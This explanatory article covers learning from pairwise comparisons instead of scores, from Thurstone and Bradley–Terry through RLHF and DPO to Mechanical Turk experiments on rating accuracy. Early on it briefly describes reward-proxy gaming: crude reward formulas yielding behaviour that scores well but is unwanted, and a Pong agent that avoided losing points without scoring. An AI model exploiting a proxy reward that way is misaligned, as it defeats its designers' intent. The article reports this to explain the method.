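# Learning from comparisons of behaviour instead of scores, and where it breaks down

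## What is learning from comparisons?

Learning from comparisons is a way of teaching a machine what people want by showing them pairs of behaviours and asking which is better. A program turns the answers into a numerical score, and the machine then trains to raise that score. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and it is now a standard stage in making chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Specialists call the method preference-based reinforcement learning when people compare stretches of behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the broader term for training on a reward that a program has learned from human judgements.

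In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward, so no human has to judge the behaviour. Most tasks outside games have no such score, and someone has to write the reward as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to express either as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what its author wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but this is hard to do for a robot with many joints and a body very different from a human's. Someone who can neither program a task nor perform it can often still recognise which of two attempts went better.

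### A robot and a cup

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee across a kitchen. Several times a second, it registers its situation (the camera image, the angles of its joints, the tilt of the cup) and takes an action, such as a small turn of the wrist. A *trajectory* is the full record of the situations and actions in one attempt, in order. A *segment* is a short piece of that record, such as two seconds of walking. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) formally defines a policy as assigning a probability distribution over actions to each situation, so the robot may act differently in the same situation.

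Each step earns a reward, and the sum of the rewards along a trajectory is the *return*. A segment has a return too. Take three segments of four steps each:

- In segment A the robot walks with the cup level and earns 0.5 at every step, which makes a return of 2.
- In segment B it does the same for three steps and then slops coffee over the rim, for a reward of −0.5. The return is 1.
- In segment C it drops the cup at the last step, for a reward of −1.5. The return is 0.

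These rewards are invented. In a real case nobody has them, and the method estimates them from people's judgements. A *rating* scores one segment on its own, say 8 out of 10 for segment A. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two segments is better. A *ranking* puts three or more in order, such as A, then B, then C. Comparisons and rankings are ordinal feedback, which gives only the order, while ratings are cardinal and also give the size of the differences. The *reward model* is a function, nowadays a neural network, that a program fits to such judgements. It then assigns a number to any behaviour, including behaviour that no person has looked at.

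### The procedure

Christiano and colleagues built the version that most later work takes as its reference. It uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model.

The robot acts under its current policy, which at first produces mostly random movement, and the program stores the trajectories. The program cuts pairs of short clips from these trajectories and shows them to a person. In the 2017 experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds. The two clips generally begin in different situations. For example, the robot may be halfway across the kitchen in one and still at the counter in the other. The person can answer that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, they are equally good, or "I can't compare these". The program records a clear choice with full weight on the winner and a tie with a weight of one half on each clip. It leaves out pairs the person could not compare.

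Next, the program adjusts the reward model until the returns it assigns agree as well as possible with the choices people have made so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, with the reward model's output in the place of a real reward. The improved policy produces new trajectories, these supply new pairs, and the cycle starts again. (In the actual system the three processes ran side by side and not in turn.)

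Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training matters because a reward model fitted once to early, clumsy behaviour has no data about what a better policy will do. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, their agent for Pong, the table-tennis video game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

To choose which pairs to ask about, they fitted several reward models to different random samples of the data and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

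### From choices to numbers

The fitting step needs a formula for how often a person will prefer one segment to another, given their returns. Write R(A) for the return that the reward model assigns to segment A. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

If the two segments have equal returns, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. As A's return rises further above the other's, this probability approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the worse segment always has some chance of being preferred.

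To fit the reward model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities match the recorded answers:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ · log P(first preferred) + μ₂ · log P(second preferred) ].

The sum runs over all recorded pairs. The weights μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 when the person chose the first segment, 0 and 1 when they chose the second, and one half each for a tie. For a clear choice, then, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to that choice. With the three segments of the cup example the figures are these:

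| Pair | Returns | Gap | Predicted share preferring the first | Loss if the person picks the first | Loss if the person picks the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 and 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| B and C | 1 and 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| A and C | 2 and 0 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

An unexpected answer adds much more to the loss than an expected one, and it also changes the returns more. In this example, the model predicts that someone will prefer A to B with probability 0.73. If they prefer B, the fit narrows the gap between the two returns in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model gave to the opposite answer. If they prefer A, the fit widens the gap in proportion to only 0.27. The two effects balance when 73 answers in 100 favour A, so the frequency of the answers determines the size of the gap. If 88 in 100 had favoured A, the fitted gap would be about 2.

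If everybody always preferred A, no contrary answers would reduce the fitted gap between A and B, so it would grow without limit unless something else restrained it. Christiano and colleagues penalised large parameters, which restrains the gap. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that raters make slips however large the difference is. Under that assumption, the prediction for a gap of 2 drops from 88% to 84%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

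Each label applies to a whole segment, but the reward model has to produce a number for every step. No label marks the spill in segment B as the bad moment. The model learns to give spilling a low reward because, across many pairs, segments with a spill repeatedly lose to otherwise similar segments.

The Plackett–Luce model, which Lambert gives as the extension to several alternatives, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best alternative, then of the best one remaining, and so on. If segments A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability e²/(e² + e + 1), or 67%. B then beats C with probability 73%, so the full order A, B, C has a probability of 49%. For two alternatives, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

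### Differences without levels

Only the difference R(A) − R(B) enters the probability formula. Suppose we add 3 to the reward of every step. Each four-step segment gains 12, the returns become 14, 13 and 12, and the gaps remain 1, 1 and 2. Every percentage in the table stays as it was, and so does every loss. The same holds for any constant c, since

(R(A) + c) − (R(B) + c) = R(A) − R(B).

(The segments must have equal numbers of steps, or a constant added to every step would add more to the longer one's total.) So comparisons alone can't establish whether the three attempts were all very good or all very bad, however many we collect, because they only determine the differences between attempts. The same problem arises with text. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often better than the alternative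 without being correct, and that both may be wrong.

The undetermined level of the rewards does no harm in training the policy if all attempts last equally long, because adding a constant to the reward at every step then raises every policy's return by the same amount. It does matter if an attempt can end early. For example, a robot that earned 3 at every step just for continuing could increase its return by taking longer to finish. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training on them, and gave as one reason that the comparisons don't determine the rewards' level.

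### Ninety years from handwriting to backflips

The statistics are much older than the robots. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure such things as the excellence of handwriting specimens and children's drawings. He began from the fact that people are inconsistent: shown the same pair on different occasions, they give different answers. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate around a most common value, and he spaced his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest of his five cases, where all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, the distance between two of them is

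S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂,

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgements in favour of the first. If the two split the judgements evenly, x₁₂ is zero and so is the distance. The unit of the scale is the size of the fluctuation, and its origin is arbitrary: one specimen simply gets the value zero. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* Thurstone added that for qualities without a physical measure there can be no objective test of a correct judgement, only proportions of similar ones. People who compare the answers of a chatbot for tone are in the same position.

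Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalled that his interest came from taste testing, where there is no natural measuring scale and too many samples at once tire the senses. He noted that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had apparently proposed the same model for chess in 1929. The Bradley–Terry model uses logistic noise where Thurstone's uses normal noise, and Bradley found that the two give very similar results. In the cup example, if we stretch the normal curve so that a gap of 1 again yields 73%, a gap of 2 yields 89%, compared with 88% under Bradley–Terry.

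The model can predict preferences between items that were never compared. In one of Bradley's data sets, tasters made 372 comparisons among four variants of a product, but none between the third and the fourth. The model still placed both on one scale, using their results against the other two, and the fitted values imply that about 62% of tasters would prefer the third to the fourth. This works because the model assumes that a single scale determines every preference, so the three gaps between four items are enough to predict the results for all six pairs. A reward model relies on the same assumption, on a far larger scale, when it scores behaviour that no one has judged. The assumption can fail. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted his food and consumer data well, and that where it did not, one or more of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

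Researchers were using comparisons in reinforcement learning several years before 2017. Some asked people to judge whole trajectories, which Christiano and colleagues estimate takes about ten times as much human time per answer as judging short clips. In another early system, TAMER, a person scored the agent's behaviour while watching it. Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach by combining short clips with deep neural networks. With several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, their agents performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots, with more mixed results on Atari games. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no existing reward function.

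They asked for comparisons instead of scores mainly because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks. This reasoning dates from 2017 and reflects their experience with raters watching clips of a second or two. They gave no figures on the raters' consistency. They also had a technical reason. The size of rewards varied a great deal on the robot tasks, which made it hard for a network to predict scores directly, and predicting which clip wins a comparison smooths out much of that variation.

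### Language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For RLHF the prompt serves as the situation and the whole answer as the action, and the reward model gives a single number to the complete answer. There is usually no further sequence of situations. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples of the task. They then have it produce pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people which answer is better, and fit a reward model with the loss given above. In the last phase they train the language model to maximise

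average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and π the language model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, the model as it stood after the first phase, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what people compared. Without it the language model could also collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

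Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the best policy under the objective above has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

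Nobody can practicably compute Z(x), since the possible answers are far too many. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to that prompt, and constants drop out of the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model itself:

loss = − log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

with y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The program minimises this over a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling new answers along the way. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order.

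The language model's own probabilities thus serve as the reward. With β at 0.1, an implied gap of 1 between two answers means that the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one have risen about 22,000-fold relative to the starting model. Such a large change is possible because the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of tokens, so small changes in each token's probability multiply. In the 2023 experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did better than the standard reinforcement learning approach at controlling the sentiment of a text and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. According to Lambert, the first influential models trained with DPO did not appear until the autumn, and they depended on someone finding that the method needs a lower learning rate.

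The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes replacing numerical reward labels with comparisons as central to RLHF. DPO also learns from comparisons, but without training a separate reward model.

Developers no longer rely on comparisons alone. Since late 2024 they have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the outcome, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Lambert now counts RLHF as one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. In his account, preference training mostly shapes style and qualities that are hard to quantify, while verifiable rewards raise performance where a checker exists. Developers often combine the two. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through large-scale training on checkable problems, followed by a final stage that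 mixed such problems with reward models for general preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, also combines the two, placing preference tuning before the reward-driven training on reasoning tasks.

The case for keeping comparisons is that many tasks have no checker. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute the growing reliance on human feedback to the difficulty of building reliable verifiers for realistic language tasks. They argue that people judge an answer partly against what else might have been written, so a comparison reflects regret and not simply a difference in reward, as is usually assumed.

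People no longer do all the comparing themselves, and their share is harder to establish. *What Broke & Why* describes the judge in preference tuning as a human or, more often, a small network trained to predict human taste. Developers also build pairs automatically, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the newest models' training is unknown.

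## When does a comparison tell more than a score?

If a teacher gives one essay 14 points and another 11, we know which she thinks is better and by how much. If we know only the order, we can't recover the scores. A comparison therefore seems to contain at most part of the information in two scores, and a developer who asks for comparisons instead seems to lose information.

Information theory has a precise form of this argument, the data processing inequality. Let X be the true quality of the items, Y the scores that a person gives them, and Z anything that a program computes from Y alone, such as the order of the scores. Then

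I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. However cleverly the program processes the scores, it can't extract more about quality than they contain. The number of possible answers points the same way. A choice between two items yields at most one bit, while a score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values and could in principle carry 6.7 bits.

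The inequality holds only if Z comes from Y. It would cover a person's direct comparison only if the person silently scored both items and subtracted, with the same errors as in scores given aloud. Most people asked which of two circles is bigger don't first estimate the area of each. They look at both, and may make smaller mistakes that way than they would by estimating. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) set out to test whether they do in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*

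### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, and paid 20 cents per job. For each task, they recruited 100 people and randomly assigned each person to score or to compare. People estimated what fraction of a box a circle filled (25 circles), the ages of ten people in photographs, the distances between sixteen pairs of American cities, the number of misspelled words in each of eight paragraphs, and the pitch of ten piano notes. They also judged ten advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, and twenty images for relevance to the search query "Internet".

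The scoring group typed in a number for each question, while the comparison group saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. To make the two groups' results comparable, Shah and colleagues turned each person's scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted a tie as half an error.

The same six researchers described the experiments again a year later in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), and several figures had changed. Where the two accounts differ, the table gives the 2014 figure before the arrow and the 2015 figure after it.

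| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 18% → 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% → 20% | 84 s | 305 s → 144 s |
| Misspellings | 40% | 46% → 42% | 144 s → 316 s | 525 s |
| Sounds | 20% | 31% → 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% → 44% | 31% → 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
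| Image relevance | 22% → 31% | 27% → 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

In the 2014 figures, comparing beats scoring on every task. This would be very unlikely if people compared by scoring silently, so the experiments undermine that objection. The size of the advantage is much less certain. The most striking case in 2014 was city distances, where 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from scores, barely better than guessing. In the 2015 figures, the 46% is 20%. The time for scoring distances also drops from 305 seconds to 144, the number in the 2014 row for misspellings, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.

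The 2015 paper also reports the spread of the answers. A rough calculation from that spread, with about 50 people in each group, suggests that the gaps for circles and sounds are too large to be due to chance. The gaps of two to four points for ages, distances and misspellings could easily be due to chance.

Taglines and image relevance have no correct answers, so the "error" for these two tasks is the share of answers that disagreed with one another. People may disagree because their tastes differ rather than because they judge carelessly. This makes the results harder to apply to chatbots, since rating a tagline is probably the closest of the seven tasks to rating a chatbot's answer. Tagline rating is also the only task where scoring did better than comparison in the revised figures, though only slightly.

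The times also need careful interpretation, because Shah and colleagues never state how many pairs each person judged. Both groups worked through the same questions, but the comparing group saw them in pairs. If every question appeared only once, ten photographs would make five comparisons, half as many answers as in the scoring version. That would fit a remark in their appendix that the comparisons of ages didn't link all ten photographs together. For distances, misspellings and sounds, they later fitted a model that requires such links, so in those tasks the pairs must have overlapped or differed from person to person.

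If the comparing group gave half as many answers, then on the revised figures a single comparison took longer than a single score on five of the seven tasks. For circles, it would be about 7.8 seconds for a comparison and 7.2 for a score. The experiments show that people get through the same material faster by comparing, in roughly half the time on most tasks, but they don't show that one comparison takes half as long as one score.

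### How much one comparison reveals

Even an accurate comparison yields only a yes or a no. The Thurstone model, which assumes normally distributed noise, allows us to calculate how much this costs. Suppose a person perceives the true gap g between two items plus an error with standard deviation σ, and reports only whether the result is above or below zero. The probability that they prefer the first item is

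P = Φ(g/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Fisher information measures how precisely one answer determines g: its inverse is the variance, per answer, of the best possible estimate from many answers. For a yes-or-no answer it equals

(dP/dg)² / [P(1 − P)].

The numerator is large if a small change in the gap shifts the probability a lot. The denominator is the variance of the answer itself. The slope dP/dg is φ(g/σ)/σ, with φ for the normal density. If the two items are exactly equal, φ(0) is 1/√(2π) and P is one half, so the information is

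[1/(2πσ²)] / (1/4) = (2/π) · (1/σ²) ≈ 0.64/σ².

If the person had reported the perceived gap as a number, with the same error, the information would have been 1/σ². For a near-tie, the comparison therefore keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the noisy difference, which is a small loss given that it records only the sign. About 157 comparisons then give as much information as 100 numerical reports.

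The share falls as the pair becomes more lopsided:

| True gap | Share preferring the better item | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.5 σ | 69% | 58% |
| 1 σ | 84% | 44% |
| 2 σ | 98% | 13% |
| 3 σ | 99.9% | 1.5% |

If you ask people who is older, a schoolchild or a pensioner, they all give the same answer, whether the gap is fifty years or sixty. Estimates of the two ages would at least distinguish these cases.

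The choice of pairs therefore matters. The calculation also assumes that people give a usable answer to near-ties, but some evaluators can't decide in those cases.

### How noisy may comparisons be?

A comparison usually has less noise than a score but discards part of what the person perceived. To find out which effect matters more, Shah and colleagues compared the errors that remain after the best possible analysis of n judgements about d items. They used the Thurstone model for comparisons and assumed that a score is the true quality plus normally distributed noise. The standard deviation of the noise is σ_c in a score and σ_o in a comparison.

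For scores the result is simple. Each item receives n/d scores, and averaging them leaves a mean squared error per item of

dσ_c²/n.

For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs they could only give limits. If all qualities lie between −B and B and n is large enough, the error per item in the worst case lies between

0.0008 · κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]. This is the chance that an item at the top of the range beats one at the bottom, times the chance that it loses.

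The error in both results is proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of judgements halves it and doubling the number of items doubles it. A developer can therefore choose between the two methods from the noise levels and the range of qualities, without knowing how many items or judgements there will be. Shah and colleagues point out that there was no obvious reason to expect this. They recommend collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and using them to estimate the noise.

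However, the constants are far too loose to settle most actual cases. If B = 1 and σ_o = 2, then κ is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.133, and 5/κ² is about 281. The theorem then guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if the variance of the score noise is more than 281 times that of the comparison noise. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores would typically have to be off by 33 units, more than sixteen times the width of the scale. The theorem guarantees an advantage for scores only if they are typically off by less than about 1% of the scale's width. Between these limits, it doesn't establish which method is better. Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to future work. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, have since raised the lower limit, but the 281 comes from the upper one.

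The information calculation gives a much more useful boundary, at least when n is large. Each comparison involves two items, so each item takes part in 2n/d comparisons. If people reported noisy differences, the error per item would be about dσ_o²/(2n) when there are many items. Since they report only the sign, and a near-tie keeps 2/π of the information, we divide by 2/π and get

(π/4) · dσ_o²/n ≈ 0.79 · dσ_o²/n.

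For equal numbers of judgements, comparisons of near-ties therefore give better estimates than scores when σ_o is less than about 1.13 σ_c. With B = 1 and σ_o = 2, no gap exceeds one standard deviation of the comparison noise. Every pair then keeps at least 44% of the information, and the factor rises from 0.79 to at most 1.14. The break-even point is therefore where the two variances are roughly equal, rather than where one is 281 times the other.

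If someone compares two items by silently scoring both, two independent errors enter the difference, so σ_o = √2 · σ_c, or 1.41 σ_c. Estimates from their comparisons would have an error 57% larger than estimates from their scores. The data processing inequality leads us to expect this loss. To match the accuracy of scores, a direct comparison has to be at least 20% less noisy than the difference between two scores.

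The Mechanical Turk experiments don't establish this much. In the journal version of the 2015 paper, Shah et al. conclude from them only that σ_o is less than √2 · σ_c, or about 1.41 σ_c. If σ_o is between 1.13 σ_c and 1.41 σ_c, direct comparisons contain fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores, but an equal number of scores still gives better estimates. The published times don't show that comparisons are twice as fast as scores, but if they were, a developer could collect twice as many in the same time, and the lower boundary would move from 1.13 σ_c to 1.6 σ_c.

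Shah and colleagues also fitted both models to their own data for three of the tasks. They couldn't use the others because taglines and images had no correct answers, every person had seen different circles, and the age comparisons didn't link all the photographs. They picked five people at random from each group, estimated the qualities from their answers, rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, and repeated this 100 times. The averages below include Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

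| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Sounds | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons recovered the order better than scores on all three tasks. Scores had lower squared error, which also reflects the size of the gaps, for misspellings, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. In the revised figures, the two kinds of judgement were closest in noise on this task, so the theory predicts roughly this near-tie.

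The tau of 0.085 in the row for distances raises the earlier doubt again. It means that the pooled scores of five people put only about 54% of pairs in the right order. This fits the 46% error in the 2014 table but is hard to reconcile with the revised table, where individual scorers got 80% of consecutive pairs right. The 2015 paper still repeats the tau unchanged. The results for circles and sounds are therefore safer evidence for comparisons.

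### Why scores are noisy

People use scales differently. One reviewer may give every paper between 0.6 and 1, and another may never go above 0.4. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes a less regular difference, in which one reviewer's 0.2 corresponds to another's 0.1 but the first reviewer's 0.3 corresponds to the other's 0.9. Subtracting each reviewer's average score would correct the first difference but not the second.

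Suppose that a person's scores typically vary by one point around their own standard, and that standards differ between people by 1.5 points. If one person scores two items, the difference between the scores has a typical error of 1.4 points. If two people score one item each, the error is 2.5 points. When one person compares two items, the result is the same whatever personal scale they use, as long as better items get higher scores on it.

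Correcting the scores afterwards is difficult. John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah, who quote him, note that each person often gives too few scores to estimate their scale. A reviewer with a low average may be strict or may have received weak papers.

Differences between personal scales can't explain the Mechanical Turk results, though, because each score there was compared only with another score from the same person. Some of the noise must arise within one person, and a drifting standard is a likely source. A teacher's idea of what deserves 14 points may change between the first essay and the hundredth. Shah and colleagues mention biases that vary over time and cite the psychologists Stewart, Brown and Chater, who argued in 2005 that people identify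 even a single stimulus by relating it to others. If so, a score depends partly on what the person had seen before. In a comparison, the person sees both items together, so a change of standard affects them equally.

Scores can also be equal when the items differ. Someone who has given the third essay full marks cannot give a better one a higher score, and someone who scores in steps of ten points will give the same score to items they could tell apart. The circle task shows signs of this. In the revised figures, the error for scores had a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.31. If every pair had counted as simply right or wrong, the standard deviation would have been √(0.17 × 0.83), or 0.38. The smaller figure implies that about 18% of the pairs were ties, each counted as half an error. Ties then account for about 9 of the 17 percentage points of error, and the scores put only about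 8% of pairs in the wrong order, against 6% for direct comparisons. So for circles, much of the advantage of comparing seems to come from forcing a choice between items that received equal scores.

A finer scale would reduce the ties, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, warn that it may overwhelm people and make them less consistent. They tested an alternative, best–worst scaling, on judgments of how positive or negative expressions are. A person sees several items, usually four, and picks the highest and the lowest. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), which applied the method to emotion in tweets, explains that these two choices settle five of the six pairs among four items. If A is the best and D the worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. With the same total number of annotations, Kiritchenko and Mohammad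 found best–worst scaling significantly more reliable than a rating scale. However, an annotator has to read four items to answer one question, so an equal number of annotations need not mean equal effort.

### Comparing instead of marking

Schools and universities have the longest experience of choosing between comparisons and scores. Before 1792, Cambridge examiners met at 5 p.m. on the last day of the examinations, went through each student's 19 papers, and published a rank order at midnight. As student numbers rose, William Farish introduced marks for every answer and ranked students by their totals. Marks made large examinations manageable and limited personal bias. They also showed how far apart students were, which a ranking does not. In one year around 1863, the best student scored 7,634 out of 17,000 and the second best 4,123.

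Comparison returned in the 1990s, when Alastair Pollitt introduced it to British examination boards that wanted to know whether their A levels were equally demanding. Previously, judges had judged a script from one board against another board's official standard. Under the new method, they decided which of two scripts was better, and a statistical model placed all the scripts on one scale.

In a trial in late 2009, 54 judges compared 1,000 pieces of writing by primary school pupils. After 16 judgements per script, or 8,000 comparisons in all, the resulting scale had a reliability of 0.96, meaning that 96% of the variation in estimated quality reflected real differences between scripts. After later development, the method reached 0.93 with only about nine judgements per script, at roughly the cost of marking each script once.

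These values are very high for writing assessment, but they may overstate the method's reliability. After each round, the adaptive system paired scripts whose current estimates were close, because near-ties are the most informative. Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello have questioned whether this pairing makes the results more reliable or mainly inflates the reliability coefficient. High reliability also doesn't show that the judges rewarded the right qualities, since judges who all preferred neat handwriting would agree with one another.

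Comparisons also appeal to people who run large online courses, where students have to grade each other's work. These students have no training in grading, and Joachims (2014), in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, draws on what he calls broad evidence that ordinal feedback is easier to give.

### What scores still contain

Wang and Shah prove that scores can be more useful than the order they imply, even when each person's scale is arbitrarily strange. This contradicts what they describe as a common belief among researchers who work with crowdsourced judgements, that only the order of each person's scores should be kept. In their basic case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. The reviewers' scales are unknown, and an adversary may even have chosen them. The only condition is that each reviewer would give a better paper a higher score.

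Nobody has scored both papers, so there are no rankings to use, and a method that relies on rankings can only toss a coin. Picking the paper with the higher score doesn't reliably help. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.9 against 0.1 and is correctly picked. If the strict reviewer gets it, it scores 0.3 against 0.7 and the worse paper is picked. Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule succeeds half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can beat the coin toss under every possible pair of scales.

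A randomised rule can. It picks the paper with the higher score with probability

[1 + w(gap)] / 2,

where w is any strictly increasing function from 0 towards 1, for example w(x) = x/(1 + x). The rule trusts a large gap between the scores more than a small one. Write a for the better paper's lead in the first assignment and b for its lead in the second, with f₁ and f₂ for the reviewers' scales and x₁ > x₂ for the papers' true values. Then

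a + b = [f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] = [f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)].

Both brackets on the right are positive, since each reviewer prefers the better paper. So if the worse paper scores higher in one assignment, the better paper must score higher in the other, and by a larger margin. In the example, the better paper's leads are 0.8 and −0.4. The rule picks the better paper with probability 72% in the first case and 36% in the second, an average of 54%.

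The advantage is only four percentage points, and an adversary could shrink it further but never eliminate it. Wang and Shah use the same idea to improve on methods that combine the rankings of many reviewers.

This doesn't contradict the Mechanical Turk results, on which Shah also worked. The proof assumes that a person's scores agree with how they would rank the items. Wang and Shah say that this may fail when people spend only moments on each question, and that such people often find ranking easier and faster. The proof is meant for careful work such as peer review or laboratory product tests. Its basic case also assumes that no reviewer sees both papers. A reviewer who read both, with the same perfect consistency, would always identify the better one. The advantage of scores is clearest where no one can see both items, as when a company shows each visitor only one of two versions of a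 web page.

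## Do systems trained on comparisons do better than systems trained on ratings?

The Mechanical Turk experiments measured how accurate people's answers were, but a developer cares more about how well the trained system behaves. More accurate answers may not produce a better system, because a reward model learns from thousands of answers and some of the random errors in scores cancel out. A direct test would train one system on comparisons and another on ratings, with the same task and a similar amount of human effort. Few researchers have done this with people. In most of the direct tests on robots, a program computes the labels.

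### Good clips and bad clips

Suppose the coffee robot drops the cup in both clips. The person answers that the clips are equally good, the same answer they would give if the robot had carried the cup perfectly both times. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that people who compare clips can't tell the system that one is better but both are bad. They also suspect that a system trained on comparisons gets stuck more easily in mediocre behaviour, because comparisons don't show how far it still is from what the person wants.

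In their method, a person watches one clip at a time and puts it in one of several classes, for example from "very bad" to "very good". The reward model predicts a return for every rated clip, and the program rescales these returns to run from 0 to 1. It then sets the boundaries between the classes so that each class contains as many clips as the person put there, which gives harsh and lenient raters different boundaries. If someone rates five clips bad, three fair and two good, the program sorts the ten returns from lowest to highest and places one boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth and another halfway between the eighth and ninth.

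For a clip with rescaled return R, the probability of landing in class i, whose boundaries are b_i and b_{i+1}, is

Q(i) = exp[−k(R − b_i)(R − b_{i+1})] / Σ_j exp[−k(R − b_j)(R − b_{j+1})],

where k expresses how consistent the rater is. The product (R − b_i)(R − b_{i+1}) is negative only if R lies between the two boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability. With five equally wide classes and k = 30, a clip in the exact middle of the range has a 62% chance of the middle rating, 19% for each neighbouring one and 0.5% for each extreme. As with comparisons, the program then minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the actual ratings.

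With only two classes and a single boundary b, the formula simplifies to

Q(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − b))).

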